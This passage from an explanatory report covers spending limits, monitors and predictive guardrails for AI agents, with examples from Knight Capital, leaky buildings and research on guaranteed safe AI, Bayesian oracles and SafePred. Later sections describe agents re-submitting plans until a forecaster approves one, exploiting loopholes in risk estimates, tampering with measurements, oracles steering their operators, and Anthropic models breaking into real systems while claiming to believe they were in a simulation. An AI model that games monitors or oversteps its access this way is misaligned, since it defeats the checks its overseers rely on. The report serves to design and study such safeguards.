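METR's attacker spent money at about a fortieth of the accounting agent's rate but spent twelve times as much in total. An alarm triggered only by sudden jumps in spending could miss this. Help Net Security reports that one group of thieves deliberately avoided the victim's alerts by testing stolen keys with requests too small to trigger them.

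### Shortening the lag or slowing the agent

A firm can shorten the lag by monitoring the events that lead to a charge, which are recorded before the charge itself. AWS records the start of a new machine or a call to an AI model within minutes, but the cost can take up to a day to appear. InfoQ recommends setting alerts on those records before giving an agent any access. At the DN42 agent's average rate of spending, a warning after ten minutes would have come when the bill was about $45.

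The warning still has to lead to a stop, and stopping the agent may not stop the spending, because rented machines keep running and costing money after the program that rented them has shut down. The s in the formula therefore runs until the last machine is off.

The other way to reduce the overshoot is to limit r, which a firm can often do without billing data. Suppose the invented firm's agent may hold at most 50 machines, each costing at most $2 an hour. It can then spend at most $100 an hour, so a 24-hour lag allows an overshoot of $2,400, and a trigger at $17,600 keeps the total within $20,000. The cap has to cover the type of machine as well as the number, because fifty machines at $30 an hour would cost $36,000 in a day. Tobias Schmidt, a consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends account-wide rules that block expensive types of machine.

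Churchill, whose company runs its own fleet of agents, argues for a check before each paid call, with a ceiling on both total cost and the number of calls in a given period. A payment gate that reserves money before it pays works the same way and has no lag for the payments it covers. For the accounting agent, a ceiling of 200 calls would have stopped the loop at roughly $670, if each call cost about the average of $3.33. But a month-end reconciliation might legitimately need more than 200 calls, and the ceiling would then stop the agent before it finished. Churchill would also have an agent stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve. That would have ended this loop sooner, but only if the agent or the software around it detected the error.

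### Knight Capital: a limit with no stop attached

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more money in under an hour than all the victims in the table combined. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders reactivated it. That code no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders to the market.

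In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It ultimately lost over $460 million on these positions.

Knight's unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit on its total position, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The trades added an average of about $148 million in new positions a minute. At that rate, they would have passed the limit in roughly one second. A person can't react that fast, so only an automatic stop could have kept the account near its limit.

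The staff who had to react were also badly equipped:

- Knight's monitoring program showed positions only after each trade. It sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever watched it had to remember them.
- The program ran late when trading was heavy and produced inaccurate reports. The lag was therefore longest when the agent, or in this case the router, was moving fastest, and anyone who uses the overshoot formula should take the lag from a bad day.
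- Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the cause while the orders kept going out.
- One attempted repair removed the new software from the seven healthy servers. This activated the old code on them too, and made the problem worse.

The last of these breaks the formula's assumption that spending never goes faster than r while people work on the stop, because a rushed repair can raise r. The safest stop is probably a simple one tested beforehand, such as cutting the connection to the market.

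An earlier measurement was possible here too. The SEC charged that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A program that made this comparison would have counted millions of orders going out for the 212 that came in, without having to calculate the value of any position. In the hour and a half or so before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 automatic emails about the old code, but staff didn't generally read such messages.

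### Debts that no cash meter shows

The SEC found another weakness that would have remained even with an instant meter and an instant stop. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these didn't count unfilled orders. Suppose a trader with a $10 million limit holds $9 million of stock and has five unfilled buy orders of $1 million each. The position is within the limit, but it will reach $14 million if all the orders are filled.

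To deal with this, a limit has to count exposure, meaning everything already spent plus the most that existing commitments could still cost. For the invented firm,

exposure = paid + used but not yet billed + unavoidable future payments

Suppose that halfway through the month the agent's accounts look like this:

| Item | On the cash meter | In exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases already paid for | $9,000 | $9,000 |
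| Cloud use not yet billed | $0 | $2,000 |
| Furniture ordered, payable in 60 days | $0 | $6,000 |
| Software licence at $400 a month, 11 payments left | $0 | $4,400 |
| Total | $9,000 | $21,400 |

The agent has already broken the $20,000 limit, although the cash meter shows $11,000 left to spend. The firm will learn this over the next eleven months.

The contract terms affect how much to count. If the firm can cancel the licence with a month's notice, only $400 is unavoidable, and exposure falls to $17,400. That lower figure is correct only if somebody remembers to cancel. An agent that signs up for cancellable services, then shuts down when its task ends, leaves the cancelling to people who may not know the services exist.

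Counting exposure sometimes makes the firm more cautious than it needs to be. Orders that nobody will fill and deposits that will be returned count against the limit in the meantime, so the agent will turn down some purchases it could have afforded. The firm can reduce this problem by counting the likely payment instead of the largest possible one, but that limits only average spending, and spending in a single bad month can still exceed the limit.

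Some commitments have no maximum cost. If the agent accepts a contract in which the firm promises to cover all of a customer's losses from a fault, the firm could owe whatever a court later awards. No budget can cover an unlimited amount, so the firm has to insist on a cap in the contract or use action-level permissions to forbid the agent from accepting such clauses.

### Why being inside the limit is not enough

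Commitments are one example of a more general problem, in which a state satisfies the limit now but leads unavoidably to a state that doesn't. Stopping distance shows this clearly. A warehouse cart is moving at 4 metres a second towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre a second every second. Its stopping distance is

v² / (2a) = 4² / (2 × 1) = 8 metres

where v is the speed and a is the braking power. At 10 metres from the wall, the cart can still stop. At 5 metres, it hasn't touched the wall and so hasn't broken any limit, but it will hit the wall at about 2.4 metres a second however hard it brakes. A controller that checks only "has the cart reached the wall?" would approve every moment up to the crash.

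If the controller also takes one second to react, the cart travels another 4 metres before it begins to brake, and needs 12 metres in all to stop. Those 4 metres are speed times lag, the same product as r(m + s). The cart can't avoid travelling the other 8 metres once it starts to brake, like the payments left on a contract after the agent has stopped.

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines, has a name for the states from which a limit can still be kept. Let S be the set of allowed states, as before, and let f(x, u) be the state that follows when the agent takes action u in state x. A set K inside S is control-invariant if

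for every x in K, there is an available action u such that f(x, u) is also in K

An agent that starts in K and always chooses such an action will never leave S. For the cart, with no reaction delay, K is the set of states in which the cart is at least v²/(2a) from the wall. For the firm's budget, K is the set of states in which exposure, rather than cash paid, is at most $20,000. A program that enforces the limit should therefore check whether each action would keep the next state in K. If it checks only whether the next state would be in S, it can approve an action that makes a later breach certain.

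The same test applies to work that is dangerous to leave half done. Suppose the agent is moving the firm's sales records to a new system. At the halfway point, finishing would cost $6,000 and going back would cost $2,000, and the firm can't take orders until the agent does one or the other. If the agent has $1,500 left, it is within its budget but can't afford either option. It should have set aside at least $2,000 before starting the move.

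A badly designed stop can prevent the action that K depends on. If the firm responds to an alarm by withdrawing all the agent's passwords, the agent can no longer switch off its machines or cancel its orders. Someone or something else needs to be able to do this, such as a separate program that can only switch off machines and cancel orders.

K is smaller than S, so the agent has to pass up some actions that would have turned out well. K shrinks, sometimes to nothing, as lags get longer or costs get harder to predict. For example, if an agent can spend $833 a minute and billing lags by eight hours, there is no state from which a $20,000 limit is certain to hold. The firm then has to change the agent's powers or its meter before the agent starts. Working out K also requires forecasting what each action will lead to, which is simple for a contract with fixed instalments but much harder for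 a repair that might fail next winter.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealanders learned in the 1990s and 2000s how expensive it can be to approve work before its effects are visible. Under the Building Act 1991, the country adopted a performance-based building code, which stated what a building had to achieve, including keeping out water that could cause damage, and let builders choose the method. The code in effect set limits on outcomes, and it was attractive for the same reason as a budget for an agent.

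Many builders in those years put up houses with flat, plaster-like cladding and little or no roof overhang. Rain got in through cracks and badly sealed joints, and it could not drain because there was no gap behind the cladding. Standards in the 1990s had also begun to allow frames of untreated pine, which rots quickly when it stays wet. Owners often discovered the damage only years later, after the frame had started to decay behind a wall that looked sound.

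A council or private certifier had usually approved the house when the builders finished it. The frame was dry then, so even an honest and careful moisture reading would have been satisfactory. The code usually required the main structure to last at least 50 years, but nobody can measure that on the day a house is finished. Inspectors had to judge durability from the materials and design, and many of them judged these walls wrongly.

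In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of around NZ$11.3 billion. By then many of the building companies had closed. The law also barred most claims made more than ten years after the work, so some owners discovered the rot too late to sue anyone. Councils could not close, so they paid a large share of the successful claims, and owners bore much of the rest.

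The performance-based code wasn't the only cause. British Columbia, in Canada, had a similar crisis in the same period under a more prescriptive code, and untreated timber would have been a risk under any kind of rule. But leaving the method open made the date of measurement more important. On completion day, an inspector can easily check that there is a drainage gap behind the cladding, but can't easily check that the wall will be dry in 15 years. New Zealand later required treated timber again for frames at risk, and its standard approved designs for the riskier walls now include a drained gap. Both are rules about method, which a builder has to follow whatever the moisture reading is.

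The invented firm's agent could cause the same kind of trouble by replacing a backup system with a cheaper one. Every test on the last day of the month might still pass, because a backup is needed only when something else has failed.

### What the remedies cost

Firms and governments have several ways to deal with effects that arrive late. Each covers a different length of delay, and each costs something.

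| Remedy | What it does about the delay | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Ends machines, passwords and contracts unless someone renews them | Useful things stop by accident; people spend time on renewals | The harm happens before the expiry date, or outlasts it |
| Staged release of budget | Limits what the agent can spend before the next review | Waiting, and lost discounts on large purchases | Effects take longer to appear than the gap between reviews |
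| Reversible steps | Lets the firm undo a mistake when it notices | Storage, higher prices for refundable purchases, slower work | The mistake shows up after the chance to undo it has gone |
| Held-back payment | Keeps part of the price until the work has proved itself | Suppliers charge more, and small ones may refuse | The fault costs more than the amount held back, or appears after its release |
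| Long-term liability | Makes someone pay for harm years later | Insurance, record-keeping, lawsuits | The person responsible is bankrupt or impossible to identify |

Expiry dates are the easiest protection against things an agent starts and then forgets. A machine that costs $2 an hour and switches itself off after 24 hours can cost at most $48, even if the agent crashes and nobody looks at the bill. But if the agent renews the machine automatically, the date no longer limits the cost, so someone else has to renew it.

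Staged release works when problems appear quickly. With weekly payments of $5,000, the firm will catch most billing errors before the second payment. If the effects of a bad decision take 25 days to appear, the firm will have released all four payments by then, and the stages won't have helped. Monthly stages might be long enough, but the agent would then spend much of its time waiting.

A firm can sometimes calculate whether it is worth paying to keep a decision reversible. Suppose a flight costs $300 without a refund and $400 with one. If the chance of cancelling is p, the refundable ticket costs 400 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than $300 if p is above 25%. If the trip is almost certain to go ahead, the firm would be paying for protection it will rarely use. The period in which a decision can be reversed also has to be longer than the delay before its consequences appear. An archive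 that keeps deleted files for 30 days won't help with an error that the accountants find at the end of the quarter, after the files are gone.

Holding back payment gives the supplier a reason to care about faults that appear later. If the firm keeps $800 of an $8,000 job for a year, and a badly done job has a 30% chance of failing within that year, the supplier expects to lose $240 by doing it badly. That won't deter a supplier who saves $1,000 by cutting a corner. The firm would have to hold back more or wait longer, and a small supplier may not be able to afford either. The firm also has to hold the money back from a person or a company, because an AI agent has no fee of its own and won't respond to losing one unless somebody has trained it to act as if it did.

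Long-term liability can in principle cover any delay, but it deters less the longer the delay. Suppose a builder can save $20,000 by leaving out a drainage gap, and would owe the owner $100,000 when the wall fails in ten years. If the builder thinks its company has a 40% chance of still existing then, and discounts future money at 8% a year, that debt is worth only about $18,500 to it today, so leaving out the gap is profitable. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would still be there to pay and would have a reason to ask about the gap before the wall goes up. But every builder would then pay the premium, including the careful ones.

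With AI agents, liability also depends on records. When the cheap backup fails two years later, the firm has to show which agent switched to it, on whose instructions and with what information. It can do that only if it still has the logs long after the agent's task ended, and possibly after the model was retired.

Compensation paid years later also can't undo every harm. If customers' records become public, a court can order somebody to compensate them, but it can't make the records secret again. When harm is both late and irreversible, the firm has to act on what it expects, before there is anything to measure.

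## Can predicted consequences stand in for measured ones?

A firm that can't wait for a measurement can use a prediction instead. Before the agent acts, a program predicts the state the action would lead to and blocks the action if that state would break a limit. In the earlier notation, the program checks whether g_i(x̂) ≤ L_i, where x̂ is the predicted value of the real state x.

A payment gate already uses a predicted consequence on a small scale when it subtracts a known price before any money moves. Forecasting extends the check to effects that have no price, such as a supplier going bankrupt or a software update breaking something next week, but the limit is then only as reliable as the forecast.

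### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful or safety-critical AI should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, because testing alone can miss serious failures. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
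- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the chance that it doesn't

For the invented firm, the world model would contain prices, contract terms and billing rules, and the specification would contain the limits on spending, machines, systems and time. People are hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of things a person might do and having the verifier check all of them. If a contract lets a supplier charge anything from $3,000 to $4,500, the verifier would have to show that spending would stay within budget even if the bill were $4,500.

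Such a proof establishes a conditional claim: if the world behaves as the model describes, the agent will stay within its limits. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, an agent that takes 1,000 steps is at least 90% likely to stay within its limits. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the guarantee falls to 37%. These are minimum figures, because many errors in the model won't lead to a breach. But the error rate doesn't come from the proof, so somebody has to estimate it from experience.

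Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The first is that an AI could carry out elaborate dangerous plans only if accurate models of the world were possible. This is a reasonable answer for a scheming superintelligence, but a weaker one for accidents, such as when Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records because it misunderstood its situation. The second is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

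While the agent runs, a monitor would add protection by comparing what happens with what the model predicted and handing control to a simpler backup system if the two diverged. The guarantee could also cover only a limited period, after which the agent would need a new one.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple went on to direct a programme with similar aims at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder in the UK. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, describes its original goal as showing that advanced AI can do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Another aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

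The plan has changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that it no longer seemed worthwhile to pay a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

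According to its web page, ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, and ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for uses that involve physical systems. Eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in 2027, so it has little time left to return to the wider goal.

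Software is the most promising place to start because its code largely determines what it does, so an accurate model is possible. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter with people aboard. The invented firm could probably prove that its payment gate never signs a payment above the budget, but it would need a model of its suppliers to prove that they will deliver.

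### The Bayesian oracle

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider what to do when nobody knows which model of the world is right. They keep many candidate models, called theories, and give each a weight that rises or falls with how well it predicts the evidence. They compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. If the members are all equally credible, the highest estimate of harm among them is at least as high as the correct member's.

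To exclude far-fetched theories, Bengio and colleagues rank them by weight. They keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Their main result is that

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

This holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight.

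Suppose the invented firm's agent wants to pay a new supplier in advance. Harm here means that the firm pays and receives nothing. The firm blocks any payment with an estimated risk of harm above 10%.

| Theory about the supplier | Current weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.70 | 1% |
| Slow but honest | 0.20 | 2% |
| Short of cash | 0.08 | 30% |
| Fraudulent | 0.02 | 90% |

The weighted average risk is 5.3%, so a firm that used the average would pay. With α at 0.1, only the top two theories remain, and the highest risk among them is 2%. With α at 0.05, the third theory also counts, the estimate becomes 30%, and the firm refuses.

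The guarantee requires a lower α than either of these. If all four theories started with equal weight and the firm wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The fraud theory then counts too, and the estimate is 90%. The agent can't pay this supplier in advance until evidence pushes the weights of both the fraud and cash-shortage theories below about 1.25%, and it may struggle to get that evidence without trading with the supplier.

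The rule becomes more cautious as the number of theories grows. With 1,000 equally likely theories, α has to be below 0.00005, so a single theory that predicts harm can block an action even if its weight is only one in 20,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions however much data arrives. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help.

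They tested the rule in a game with ten slot-machine arms. The agent doesn't know how much each arm pays on average, and the machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so the arms that pay best are also the most dangerous. With α close to 0, the rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the rule rejected few actions, and the agent died often. At intermediate values, the rule did about as well as the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

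Even when the researchers gave the guardrail the true theory, and so perfect forecasts, the agent still died often if the guardrail accepted any action with at most a 10% risk. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within the game's 25 steps is 1 − 0.9^25, or 93%. A firm therefore needs to limit total risk as well as the risk of each action.

The guarantee also requires that the true theory is among the candidates and that someone can calculate the weights. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate the weights with neural networks, whose errors could make the estimate of harm too low.

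### Forecasts by language models

Developers of current agents usually ask a language model to predict what an action will do. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of check to agents that operate a computer. In one example, an agent gets a project running by changing the computer's main Python version, but this breaks other software that depends on the old version.

SafePred works as follows:

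1. The agent proposes one or more actions.
2. A language model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task.
3. The model lists which written safety policies those effects would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
4. The agent may choose among actions whose score is at or below a threshold.
5. If there are none, it receives written advice, revises its plan and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

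Chen and colleagues report safety rates above 97.6% on two benchmarks, and up to 21.4% better task performance than checks that judge only the present situation. But the performance gain came from WASP, a benchmark on which they class every attack as a short-term risk, so it is weak evidence that the system can foresee delayed harm. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies a similar method to phone apps, predicting the result of each action before the agent carries it out.

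Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether the forecasts themselves make agents safer. Four models worked with no forecasts, with forecasts they could request and ignore, or with a gate that checked each eligible action and blocked those it predicted to be unsafe. The tasks came from HarnessAudit, which covers digital office work, and IS-Bench, which covers simulated household chores. The table shows how the results changed from no forecasts to the gate:

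| Agent | Office safety score (0–100) | Office completion score (0–100) | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four agents safer at office work, but only Gemini clearly improved at household tasks. The gate also increased average token use 6.3-fold for office tasks, from about 135,000 to 850,000 per task, and roughly tripled it for household tasks.

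Optional forecasts helped less. They lowered the office safety score for two of the four agents, and the agents requested them in only 25–47% of office runs. Agents usually changed their action after seeing a forecast, but the new action was seldom safer.

### Missed risks and false alarms

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models as forecasters on recorded runs. Several became much worse at spotting risks after the first action, even when their overall accuracy held steady. The longest forecasts covered only six actions, whereas a rotten wall or a failed backup can take years to appear.

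Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a forecaster predicts harm, because most actions are harmless. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions would cause harm. A forecaster that never raises an alarm is right 98% of the time but catches none of them. Another forecaster catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless actions, which is 49 false alarms. It is far more useful, although it is right only 94.7% of the time. But about three quarters of its alarms are false, and people tend to stop reading alarms that are mostly false.

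Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts that Qwen received at the gate, to find out whether their content mattered:

| What the agent received | Office safety score | Office completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Ordinary forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant content | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Fully inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

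A sandbox is an isolated copy of the environment in which a program can try an action without causing harm. Agents with irrelevant or inverted forecasts scored highest for safety but finished less work, and an agent that completes almost nothing has few chances to break a rule. Some of the safety gain from an ordinary gate may therefore come from interrupting the agent, whatever the forecast contains.

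Agents shown sandbox results acted no more safely than agents shown ordinary forecasts, even though the sandbox showed what an action really did. Knowing the effect of one action doesn't prevent a later action from causing harm. Some agents also stopped checking because a forecast put the risk at zero.

### One effect the model includes and one it lacks

Suppose the invented firm adds a forecaster to its purchasing agent. The world model tracks payments, unpaid bills, future instalments, machines and changed systems. The agent has already committed $14,000 when it proposes renting 40 machines for five days at $2 an hour each. The forecaster calculates

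$14,000 + (40 × 120 × $2) = $23,600

and blocks the rental, because it would break the $20,000 limit. The billing page might have taken a day to show the first charge. The check also keeps the agent among states from which it can still meet the limit, the control-invariant set of the previous section.

The agent then proposes opening the customer database to the internet, which would break none of the firm's listed limits. Every prediction is correct, and the forecaster approves the change. The change would also pass if the firm required a formal proof that it stayed within those limits.

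To block it, the firm needs access to records in its world model and a rule about that access in its specification:

| | No rule about access | Rule: customer records stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Model leaves out access settings | Approves the change | Can't check the rule |
| Model includes access settings | Approves the change, though the forecast shows it | Blocks the change |

The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to include every effect relevant to the specification. A firm whose specification has a privacy rule would not meet this definition if its world model left out access. But if the specification doesn't mention privacy, the model can leave out access and the guarantee is still valid, so a proof doesn't cover effects that nobody listed.

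The Bayesian method has the same weakness if none of its theories represents access. Even the most cautious theory can't predict a leak it doesn't represent. More data about purchases won't reveal the gap, and neither will a monitor that compares forecasts with results, because all the forecasts about spending will be right.

Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this because their method can learn what counts as harm from data, so the developer doesn't have to write down a safety rule. A theory could link public databases to harm if the data included such cases. But data about harm can be misleading. A theory in which harm means "harm that somebody recorded" makes the same predictions as the true theory until the recording fails, for example through measurement tampering. With a small enough α, the method keeps both theories and can block a first act of tampering, but only if tampering counts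 as harm under the true theory.

### Would a broader learned model help?

A language model's training text describes far more kinds of accident than the firm's manager could list. A good model's forecast of what might happen if the agent opens the database would probably cover the customers' data. This is an advantage over a model with five variables, and it makes a broad forecast worth having even without a guarantee.

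But the forecast still has to affect the decision. SafePred calculates its risk score from violations of written policies, so a predicted leak that no policy covers wouldn't raise the score. Chen and colleagues include a general policy against actions that stray from the task's long-term goals, which might catch some of these cases. The firm could instead send every unexpected effect to a person, but that would produce more false alarms.

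A broader model is also harder to check. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 is having no world model, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited. Experts can't audit everything a language model has absorbed. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations, where a firm most needs the forecast.

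The invented firm should use a small, audited model for money and machines, where it needs a strict limit, and a language model to look for other effects. It should give little weight to the language model's approval, which may only mean that the model missed a problem.

### When the agent is its own forecaster

The agent is often the best-informed forecaster of its own plan because it has read the files and may be the only system that represents what it intends to do next. In the main comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the same model chose the actions and predicted their effects.

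This arrangement can repeat the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent and a separate forecaster each overlook 10% of harmful effects. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%, but if the forecaster is a copy of the agent, they could miss the full 10%. The Anthropic models that broke into real systems claimed to believe they were in a simulation, and a copy that believed the same thing would have predicted no real harm.

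Using a different model as the forecaster doesn't remove every problem. When Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen as the agent and used Gemini 3.7 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Flash as the forecaster, the gate still improved safety but reduced the amount of work completed. Models trained on similar text may also miss the same consequences.

An agent that wants to finish its task may also gain from a wrong forecast, since it benefits from a prediction of no harm just as it does from a low meter reading. Even with an honest forecaster, it can keep revising a harmful plan until one version passes. If the forecaster wrongly passes 5% of harmful plans, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 14% after three attempts and 64% after 20. Bengio and colleagues list as an unsolved problem an agent that has learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. A cap on attempts helps,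 as long as the agent can't start again under a new task.

A separate forecaster could have goals of its own. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even an AI that can only answer questions can affect the world through its answers. It might persuade its operators to give it more control. One proposed safeguard is to let it choose only from a limited set of answers known or strongly suspected to be safe.

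The invented firm could similarly let its forecaster return only a predicted cost and a decision to allow or block. SafePred also sends the agent written advice, which helps the agent find a safer plan but gives the forecaster much more influence. Even with short answers, a forecaster could still steer the agent to one supplier by blocking all the others.

The firm can also score forecasts against later measurements. If the forecaster predicts an average bill of $100 and the real average is $140, the firm can correct the forecasts or replace the forecaster. But a blocked action produces no result, so the firm can't tell whether the block prevented harm or was a false alarm. It could test some blocked actions in a sandbox, if the sandbox reproduces the effect. Forecasts of slow effects are harder to score. The firm can check a spending forecast within days, but it may not learn whether a cheap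 backup works until the main system fails.
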